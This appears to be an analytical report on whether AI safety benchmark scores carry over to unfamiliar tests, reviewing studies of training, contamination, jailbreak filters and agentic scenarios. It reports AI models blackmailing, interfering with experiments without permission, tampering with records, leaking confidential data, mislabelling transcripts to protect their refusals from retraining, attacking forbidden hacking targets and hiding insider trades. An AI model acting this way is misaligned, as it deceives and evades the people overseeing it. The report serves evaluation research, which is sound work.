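Sonnet 4.5 showed the same problem outside the laboratory experiments. Its blackmail rate was close to zero after training on the synthetic scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Opus 4.5 had not trained on those scenarios and scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Two models can therefore score almost the same on a known failure and behave quite differently elsewhere.

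The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gives careful advice. The AI has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on the audit's main measure, which combines many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

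Here, too, the quality of the replies was decisive, and a training format unlike the test was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions left the rate at 2%, within the margin of error.

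The researchers also knew which failure they were trying to fix. They began the advice dataset by describing it to Claude as an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. They then compared many versions of their datasets by their results on the test scenarios. The low test score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had never seen the test, so the better audit result matters more.

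Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents did not target the test. In one group of smaller models, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also sped up improvement on the test scenarios, although the models never needed the tools.

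The researchers think the original failure came from a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat, while the test had the model acting through tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If they are right, rehearsing one scenario would fill only a small part of the gap, and training on principles or varied situations would fill more.

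Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. But they object to treating a test as the whole problem when it was meant as a sample of something broader.

### How often does training carry over?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence that the advice dataset isn't a lucky exception. In the study, AI agents developed training methods for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks, and tried them on small open models. For each failure, the agents worked to improve results on three to five public benchmarks at once, without seeing the test items. The leading method for every failure also improved the result on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about.

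The improvements also appeared in almost all audits with Petri. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvements did not generalise. Variety seems to help because a method that exploits the quirks of one test is unlikely to do well on the others. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguised harmful requests in three ways.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that probed the same form of each failure in new settings. They distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, for example, and note that a fix for one may not work for the other. Their results show that training can carry over within a failure mode, but not that training against flattery would stop a model from making up sources, which is the kind of improvement a higher honesty score would suggest.

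The same experiments suggest that developers could soon train against a newly published failure within days. Before proposing anything, the agents surveyed the literature on each failure, including its standard datasets and benchmarks. For flattery, 98% of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, building on a method published in 2023. For the seven failures on which human researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The comparison was uneven because the humans had no chance to refine their ideas.

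Some agents also tried to rehearse the tests. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and ten of those involved training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted. Kutasov and colleagues openly began with something similar as an experiment, so developers do not yet agree on when training counts as cheating.

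Anthropic's experience since *Teaching Claude Why* is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a post about research priorities, so it carries less weight than a controlled comparison. But Anthropic also ran the advice experiment, and the post came seven months later.

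The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises well, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. A high score on a known failure may reflect learning that applies across the domain, so it is not suspicious in itself. But neither source supports assuming that it does, and a developer who wants to claim this needs results from situations unlike both the test and the training data.

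Even training that generalises well within known failures leaves others unaddressed. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models, so their agents had nothing to train against. Developers who use benchmarks to guide safety training have the same problem, so their models will tend to improve most on the failures that a benchmark team can easily find in the literature and turn into new tests.

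## Do models that pass familiar safety tests pass unfamiliar ones?

If developers prepare models mainly for published failures, those models should do worse on unpublished tests. Several groups have compared results on familiar and unfamiliar material, and most found lower scores on the unfamiliar material, sometimes far lower. But that material usually differed in other ways too, and some of it was probably harder for any model.

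### Safety filters on newly written prompts

The largest drop comes from a study of safety filters, models that block harmful-looking requests before they reach the main model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine filters in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts.

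Part of the drop comes from a difference in the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. Most filters let nearly all harmless prompts through, which raised their public scores regardless of how well they caught harmful requests.

Young's totals allow a rough correction. The last two columns of the table estimate the share of harmful prompts each filter caught, assuming it handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts overall.

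| Filter | All public prompts, % correct | All new prompts, % correct | Harmful public prompts caught, % (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught, % (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84 | 38 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 49 | 23 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 49 | 19 |
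| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 59 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 25 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 48 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

The correction shrinks LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap from 26 points to about 3, because that filter caught few harmful prompts of either kind. Qwen3Guard's gap remains at about 60 points. The three filters that caught most of the harmful public prompts all caught a much smaller share of the new ones. This could mean they had trained on similar public material, but their scores also had the most room to fall.

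Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B. But a filter that guessed at random would have no gap between its scores on the public and new prompts. These two filters also mishandled about a third of the harmless prompts, far more than any of the others. They may have caught more of the new harmful prompts only because they block more prompts of every kind. Among the other seven filters, the three best on the public prompts were still the three best on the new ones.

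The new prompts also differ in style. Many of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while most of the new ones resemble ordinary business or research questions. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. One example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). It is arguably reasonable for a filter to allow that question, so some of the recorded errors may be disagreements about the label.

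Not all the public prompts were easy, either. The filters' combined error rate was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, but 57% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023, even though those prompts had been in circulation for years. Young accepts that the gap could come from differences in style or ability and does not prove contamination. The small number of new prompts matters less, because the resulting margin of error, about eight points, is well below the largest gaps.

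### Repeated items and obvious words

If filters and models do learn the style of public prompts, that style is easy to learn. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests. They scored each item's similarity to every other item in its set, then counted the items with at least one near-duplicate. For comparison, they did the same with samples of equal size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

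More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had an almost exact copy at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16% of its items for the 0.85 threshold, but the matching GSM8K sample had only 3.5%. There is no agreed threshold for calling two prompts duplicates, so the comparison with GSM8K is more informative than any single percentage.

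Near-duplicate items give a few requests extra weight. If 20 items ask for nearly the same thing, a model that has learned to refuse that request gains 20 correct answers. Training on one of the items also prepares the model for the other 19, even if a contamination filter removes exact copies of the test.

Newer tests can also contain requests much like those in older public datasets. Golchin and Wetter note that AdvBench and HarmBench supplied seed material for later datasets, including StrongReject and JailbreakBench. StrongReject is the jailbreak test that the Olmo 3 team kept out of development.

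Golchin and Wetter also found that both datasets rely heavily on words and phrases that openly signal bad intent, which people who mean harm would usually avoid. When they removed these cues but kept the harmful purpose, all the models they tested refused far less often. This suggests that the models had learned to react to the wording. But a request with a less obvious purpose is also harder to recognise as harmful, even for a model that has never trained on anything like AdvBench.

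The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested whether word counts alone, ignoring word order, could separate the labels in public safety datasets, such as harmful and harmless. On the 14 datasets where the test was possible, scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A model could do well on some of these datasets by learning which words to look for, but the test doesn't show whether any particular model does so.

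### The same request inside a known attack

Young's public and new prompts contain different requests, so their difficulty is hard to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same requests in two forms. It put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then repeated each request using known types of jailbreak. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret, but they come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers could have trained against similar ones.

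Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The three smaller models accounted for essentially all of the increase, and their unsafe rates rose by about 21 points on average. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

One explanation Maple and colleagues offer is that these models refused because the prompt looked like a known attack, regardless of what it asked for. Such rehearsal would make a model safer against familiar attacks, but it might not help against new ones, and it might also lead the model to refuse harmless requests that look similar. MLCommons says it may test for this separately in future. WildJailbreak already offers one way to check, because it includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

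Maple and colleagues also suggest that:

- the models may be genuinely robust to these attacks;
- they may have failed to understand the altered request, and so given a harmless answer by accident;
- the settings used to generate the replies may have affected the results;
- the grader may have missed harmful content in replies with an unusual format.

The published results can't separate these explanations. Differences in how well models understand the request especially complicate comparisons between small and large models, because some attacks only work on a model capable enough to follow them.

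The grader is a serious weakness. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human judgements, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the grader would then report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, and the reported rates are far lower. The replies in the check were presumably harder to grade than most, so these error rates can't be used to correct the main results.

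The choice of requests probably affected the size of the increase too. The team ran AILuminate's public practice prompts on 12 models and kept the prompts that drew at least two unsafe replies. It then favoured those that most models answered safely, which left plenty of room for results to get worse. The team also chose the versions of each attack that worked best on three development models. One of those, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the three small models tested, so the 21-point average may be slightly too high.

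The more reliably models refused a kind of plain request, the more their safety tended to drop under attack. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. For sexual content, which had the highest starting rate, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. A low rate on plain requests may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles the same request in another form. Maple and colleagues point out, though, that hazards with a high starting rate also had less room to get worse.

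This benchmark does not compare familiar requests with unfamiliar ones, because its plain requests came from a set that developers can obtain and its attacks were known types. It does show that changing the form of a request can raise or lower the unsafe rate, depending on the model.

### New scenarios for models that passed the old one

Anthropic had reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that models might not have been prepared for. They wrote new simulated jobs, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts for signs of serious misbehaviour.

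They then ran three of the scenarios on a range of leading models, 20 times per model. In the first, the model objected to an experiment at an AI company, and the researchers counted how often it interfered without permission. In the second, it worked for a company founder who was hiding a payment, and they counted how often it altered or created records that could conceal the evidence. In the third, managers had dismissed its legitimate safety concern, and the researchers counted how often it sent confidential information outside the company. The table shows the number of failures out of 20 for the models tested on all three.

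| Model | Interfered without permission | Tampered with records | Disclosed information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
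| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |

In the first scenario, the models that interfered disclosed the interference, except in 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and one of Kimi K2.6's.

Opus 4.5 is the most useful case because it scored 0% on the earlier agentic misalignment tests without training on similar scenarios, but still failed some of the new tests. A model can therefore pass a familiar test without being trained for it and still fail in ways the test does not cover.

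The results also varied greatly between scenarios. Grok 4.3 interfered in three runs of the first scenario but tampered with records in 19 runs of the second, while Gemini 3.5 Flash interfered in eight runs of the first and never tampered with records in the second. An average over the three scenarios would depend heavily on which one had the most weight.

In a fourth study, researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said this label would be used to train the refusal out of future models, Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for models from the four other companies with reported rates. Reversing the stated consequence cut Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts stayed the same, so the stated consequence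 must have caused the change. This is a concern for safety benchmarks that use AI models as graders, although most don't tell the grader that its labels will be used for training.

Lynch and colleagues warn that their search "was deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures". They revised the scenarios while testing them on particular models, mainly Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the first scenario, and often added details that suited those models. A low failure rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The labelling study has a similar bias, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important.

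The counts therefore show that these failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use or which company's models are safest. Small changes to a scenario can also change the counts. Opus 4.5 had more failures in earlier versions of the disclosure scenario than in the version in the table. With only 20 runs, a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

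A fair comparison with the blackmail scenario would need an equally determined search for versions of it that still elicit blackmail. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose safety training did include similar scenarios. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test. But recognition doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In the first of the new scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro said most often that it might be in a test, and it also interfered the most.

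### AILuminate's public and private prompts

MLCommons could make a much cleaner comparison. *AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, which should be about equally hard because they were drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, while the official set stays secret and determines the published grades. If a model did better on the practice set with the same grader, the likely reason would be exposure to those prompts.

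The sets are also large enough to reveal a small difference. If about 5% of a model's responses were unsafe, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points between its scores on the two sets. Yet MLCommons does not appear to have published a comparison of these scores. Its *Technical Users* says that practice results should broadly match official ones, but gives no data.

Outsiders would have difficulty making this comparison. The offline practice test uses a public grader and the official test uses a private one, so a gap in scores could come from the prompts or the grader. The online practice test uses the private grader, but MLCommons does not let developers publish those results under its name. MLCommons could make the comparison if it has kept the results of developers who took both the practice and official tests.

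It's also not entirely clear how well the public and private prompts are separated. According to *AILuminate*, the 1,200 prompts that anyone can download come from the practice set, but *Technical Users* describes them as a sample of the official test. The latter description may just be loose wording, but if it were literally true, a tenth of the official prompts would be public.

Developers have good reason to train on prompts like these, and MLCommons encourages them to use the practice test while improving their models. But its rules discourage methods that raise scores without making a system correspondingly safer, with exclusion as a possible penalty. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows how easily the prompts can become training data. The researchers built a training set to restore safe behaviour in models that had lost some of it. The set included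 533 public AILuminate prompts and 267 from SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. They then tested the models on 200 different prompts from the same two sources.

The training still prepares models for the test, because the training and test prompts share sources and hazard categories. AILuminate's practice and test sets have the same limitation. Their prompts came from the same suppliers, who could write several variants of one idea, and a random draw could put one variant in each set. Training on the practice set could then raise both scores equally. A gap between the scores would be good evidence that a model had learned particular prompts, but the lack of a gap would not rule out that it had benefited from training on similar ones.

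MLCommons also wrote reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to watch for overfitting. These would help if the official prompts leaked. Leaks can happen during testing, because a company that runs its own model normally receives every prompt sent to it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a way to prevent such leaks, using a secure computing environment that hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI used this method to run unreleased MLCommons prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

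### Unfamiliar or simply harder?

A good score on a familiar test is a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones. The drop can be close to zero or as large as 60 points, and we can't predict its size from the familiar score alone. So for a benchmark team, adding tests for well-known failures can't replace checking the rest of the domain.

It is much less clear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. People who write new safety tests often look for prompts that models will fail, so the new tests may simply be harder. The purpose of Young's new prompts was less obvious than that of many public ones, and Lynch and colleagues kept revising their scenarios until they found failures. Even a model that had never seen any safety test would probably do worse on tests chosen this way.

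To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to change a model's exposure to a test while keeping the test's difficulty the same. A random split like AILuminate's can do this for individual prompts. For a whole failure mode, the closest example is Anthropic's experiment with test-like training scenarios, which improved one model's test score but not its results on held-out audits. Most comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar tests have no such control, so researchers need a separate measure of difficulty, such as the scores of models not prepared for either test.

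## When do newer tests raise a domain score, and when do they lower it?

Whether adding a test raises or lowers a domain score doesn't depend only on the test's age. If rehearsal matters, models should do better on tests of familiar failures, even when the tests are new.

### Four combinations of age and familiarity

The grid below sorts tests by age and by how well known the failure mode is, and gives the result expected from rehearsal for each combination. A failure counts as well known if papers or public datasets described it widely before the model's safety training ended. The same test can therefore belong in the left column for a 2026 model and in the right column for a 2022 model.

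| | Well-known failure | Unfamiliar failure |
|---|---|---|
| Older test | High score that has climbed from model to model, sometimes with help from contamination | Lower score that changes slowly, because few developers prepare for it |
| Newer test | High score from the first run | Low score from the first run |

A newer test of a well-known failure, such as Pushback, can inflate the domain score, but only if the older tests include something the model handles less well. Suppose a model scores 90 on every test of a well-known failure and 60 on every test of an unfamiliar one. With five tests of each kind, its domain score is 75. Adding ten tests of well-known failures raises the score to 82.5, adding ten tests of unfamiliar failures lowers it to 67.5, and adding five of each leaves it at 75.

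If all ten original tests had covered well-known failures, the score would have started at 90, and adding more tests of that kind would not have changed it. The score might be just as inflated, but the original tests would have caused the inflation.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to examine familiarity among tests of the same age. Its 5,694 prompts cover 314 narrow risk categories, which were drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and grouped into 45 broader ones. Refusal rates across 22 models ranged from 15% to 89%. Models refused hate speech most consistently, but seldom refused requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, or requests to make automated decisions about people.

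Zeng and colleagues examined three earlier benchmarks, and none covered automated decision-making, so the category's low refusal rate is consistent with the rehearsal explanation. But the same benchmarks also missed several other categories, and later results for those look quite different. Naphade and colleagues updated AIR-BENCH in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) and tested 14 models. The table averages their results for the 12 models that received the prompts, on a scale where 1 is safest.

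| Category | Missing from all three earlier benchmarks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sowing division | Yes | 0.95 |
| Non-consensual nudity | Yes | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | No | 0.71 |
| Deterring democratic participation | Yes | 0.64 |
| Disrupting social order | Yes | 0.62 |
| Discrimination | Yes | 0.54 |
| Unfair market practices | Yes | 0.50 |
| Advice in regulated industries | No | 0.17 |
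| Automated decision-making | Yes | 0.06 |
| All categories | | 0.57 |

The seven categories missing from earlier benchmarks average 0.59, about the same as the whole benchmark. This is probably more because training against hate speech also teaches a model to refuse requests to sow division than because developers had two years to catch up after Zeng and colleagues pointed out the gaps. Meta released Llama 3 8B before AIR-Bench 2024 came out, and it averages 0.49 on those categories against 0.53 overall. A category's absence from earlier benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that models will handle it badly.

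A low score doesn't always mean that developers are unfamiliar with a failure, either. One 2024 prompt asks the model, acting as a bank's assistant, to decide on a customer's loan application, and the grading rules give no credit if the model helps, even if it adds a disclaimer. Developers may know about this risk and still want their models to do the task.

Familiarity also varies within a category, so a team that sorted whole categories into the grid would miss that variation. For example, most models refused to write hate speech about age, but many wrote it about occupation or genetic information.

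### Why benchmark teams add tests for known failures

A well-known failure already has a definition, published examples and broad agreement that it is bad, so a team can write grading rules before seeing any replies and cite papers or regulations to justify including the test. For an unfamiliar failure, the team would have to write the definition, find examples and make the case that it is bad.

The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues is consistent with this. They sorted the benchmarks using a risk-management grid based on whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. The 170 benchmarks (81%) that cover only well-understood risks rely on predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that people expect but do not yet understand well. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented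 but safety researchers rarely test, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Yu and colleagues describe typical benchmark prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". They found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate, though they caution that their counts show general trends and are not precise. Because the review covers whole benchmarks, it doesn't show what share of later-added tests target known failures, or whether developers had already trained against those failures.

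Some teams build a preference for known failures into their selection rules. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, had AI models write 3,350 questions in Japanese that violated medical ethics guidelines. They put each question to five other models and kept it only if at least two refused, which left 1,935. This is a cheap way to remove questions that aren't really harmful. But it also removes any harmful question that four or five of the models would answer, and those are the questions on which models most need testing. (The team then built the remaining questions into longer conversations meant to get around refusals, so the finished benchmark isn't easy.)

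AIR-BENCH Live favours known risks in a different way. A program searches government and policy websites for new rules, and a filter keeps only clauses that mention a concrete harm, such as fraud or weapons. The first update added 21 narrow categories based on 31 clauses from 2024 to 2026. The new categories include autonomous cyberattacks, fake media in elections and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

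The program can find a risk only after someone has written about it in a public policy document, which developers can also read. So although the harms that Naphade and colleagues call genuinely novel are new to the benchmark, some of the new categories may belong in the grid's left column.

Incidents also lead to new tests of known failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the company wrote after a security incident involving its earlier models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model extremely hard hacking problems while an easier but forbidden target is within reach. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI says it built no training scenarios specifically for this test, although its training penalised cheating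 and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

For the same release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested for a closely related failure that models had recently shown: attacking outside software projects while trying to solve a hacking problem. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs. On a scale where higher scores mean better behaviour, Astra would score 100 on OpenAI's test and 88 on the institute's. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra failed in only 2 of 500 runs. The domain score could therefore depend on which of these tests a team added, even though both cover recently publicised failures.

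### Keeping the items that models fail

Benchmark teams also have a reason to make new tests hard, because a test on which every model scores close to 100 can't distinguish between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its recent models were nearly perfect on its standard test for disallowed content. OpenAI therefore introduced a harder set of longer conversations, called Production Benchmarks, and warned that scores on it would be lower by design. It reported the two sets separately and planned to stop publishing the old one. If it had averaged them, the score would have fallen without any change in the models.

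The harder set, Production Benchmarks, also showed differences between models that the standard set had not. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two open models were generally within a point or two of o4-mini on the standard set but tended to do significantly better than it on the harder one.

A newer test can lower a domain score substantially even when it measures a well-known failure, such as prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for one set of prompt injection attacks through connected apps and for a second set with largely the same format but stronger attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.1 out of 100 on the first set and 56.8 on the second. Adding the second set with equal weight would have lowered its average by about 20 points.

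The effect didn't last, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 and 91.0 on the same two sets. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both because recent models had saturated them. A hard new test of a known failure may therefore lower the average at first and raise it a few models later.

Some researchers use a formal procedure to select tests that models fail. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a program that builds a benchmark from image-question pairs. The program favours pairs that draw obviously harmful responses and that separate safer models from less safe ones, while keeping the scenarios varied.

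*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined an earlier form of this practice, in which a model filters out the easier items from tests of language understanding. The filtering lowered scores for all the models tested, and stronger filter models produced harder tests. The filtered tests also had a higher proportion of items on which human annotators disagreed. In a safety test, such items could lower scores because people don't agree on what the model should have done.

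Choosing items that one model fails also makes other models look better by comparison. Suppose two equally safe models, A and B, each fail 20 of 100 candidate prompts, with 10 failures in common. A team that keeps only the 20 prompts A failed will report a score of 0% for A and 50% for B.

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra probably has some of this bias. Other AI models wrote the prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those GPT models to score lower for that reason. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show whether Astra's training carried over to new attacks. But that half was also written to break earlier models, so Astra's real improvement may be smaller than the difference in scores.

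A new test can also be hard because it puts a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar form. *SayDo* (2026) covers physical hazards, such as lighting a candle just below a curtain, in settings that range from chat to direct control of a robot. Models carried out the hazardous action in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% in direct robot control. Safety training based on chat may have carried over poorly to robot control, but models may also find it harder to keep track of hazards while operating a robot.

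### AIR-Bench before and after its rewrite

For AIR-BENCH Live, Naphade and colleagues replaced all the 2024 prompts to make them more realistic, since some of the originals used exaggerated dialect. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the new prompts in the style of randomly chosen fictional people, and a larger model criticised the drafts. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote a second version of each prompt that opened with an appeal to authority. The team didn't filter out prompts that models refused, so any added difficulty came from how the prompts were worded or what they covered.

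The team compared the two versions by running 14 models on the old prompts and on the English versions of the new ones, with the same AI grader for both. A refusal scored 1, an evasive or partial answer 0.5, and full compliance 0.

| Model | Change | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (all prompts blocked) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (all prompts blocked) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
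| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
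| Mistral Large | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Scores fell by 0.06 on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached them, so their scores don't measure how the models would have replied. Without those two, the average drop was 0.07.

The new English set has 670 prompts, so chance could move a score by about 0.04. The changes for five models, including the small rises for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, may be noise. The drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are much too large to be noise. Kimi K2 fell from second to seventh among the 12 models that received the prompts.

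Naphade and colleagues say the largest drops were among the more compliant models, which more often go along with harmful requests. Kimi K2 doesn't fit that description well, since it was one of the safest models on the old prompts.

Contamination might explain some of the largest drops. The old prompts had been public since 2024, so Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 could have trained on them or on similar material. But Llama 3 8B came out three months before those prompts, and its score still fell by 0.09, so a rewrite can evidently lower a score by that much even if the model never saw the original wording. The drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were about twice as large, so contamination may have contributed, but the size of the drops doesn't prove it.

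Models' results on the 21 new risk categories matter more for score inflation, but Naphade and colleagues do not report them separately. They placed the new categories inside existing broader ones and published only the broader categories' scores, which mix new risks with rewritten prompts for old risks.

The new categories have two English prompts each, so they make up 42 of the 670 prompts, or about 6%. If Kimi K2 had scored 0 on all 42 and done as well as before on the rest, its overall score would have dropped by only 0.05. Most of its 0.19 drop must therefore come from the rewritten prompts.

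The limit is less informative for the average. Scores of 0 on all the new categories could account for 0.04 of the 0.07 drop in the 12 models' average. The models may also have done very well on the new categories, in which case the rewritten prompts were harder than the average suggests. So we can't tell whether adding the new risks raised or lowered the benchmark's score. Separate averages for the new and old categories would show which.

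Comparing only the headline scores could also be misleading because the languages differ. The 2024 prompts were all in English, while the overall score on AIR-BENCH Live includes Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's English score fell only from 0.67 to 0.65, but its overall score on AIR-BENCH Live was 0.53.

The comparison also depends on a single grader, GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that wrote the new prompts. Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that using only one judge may have introduced bias.

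### A published prompt that drew more failures

Exposure to a published test doesn't necessarily help a model pass it. In January 2026, Aithos, a foundation that works on the reliability of AI decisions, published *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a study of a well-known prompt about insider trading. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had published the prompt in November 2023, along with evidence that GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then hid its reason.

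Aithos wrote 200 rewordings of the prompt, 50 in each of four length groups, ranging from much shorter to much longer than the original. It ran each one 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the trade.

Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording and at similar rates on versions of about the same length, but almost never on much shorter or much longer versions. Llama 3.3 almost never failed on much shorter versions, but it failed in more than 85% of runs with the published wording and often on versions of similar length. Aithos gives conflicting accounts of Llama's results on much longer versions.

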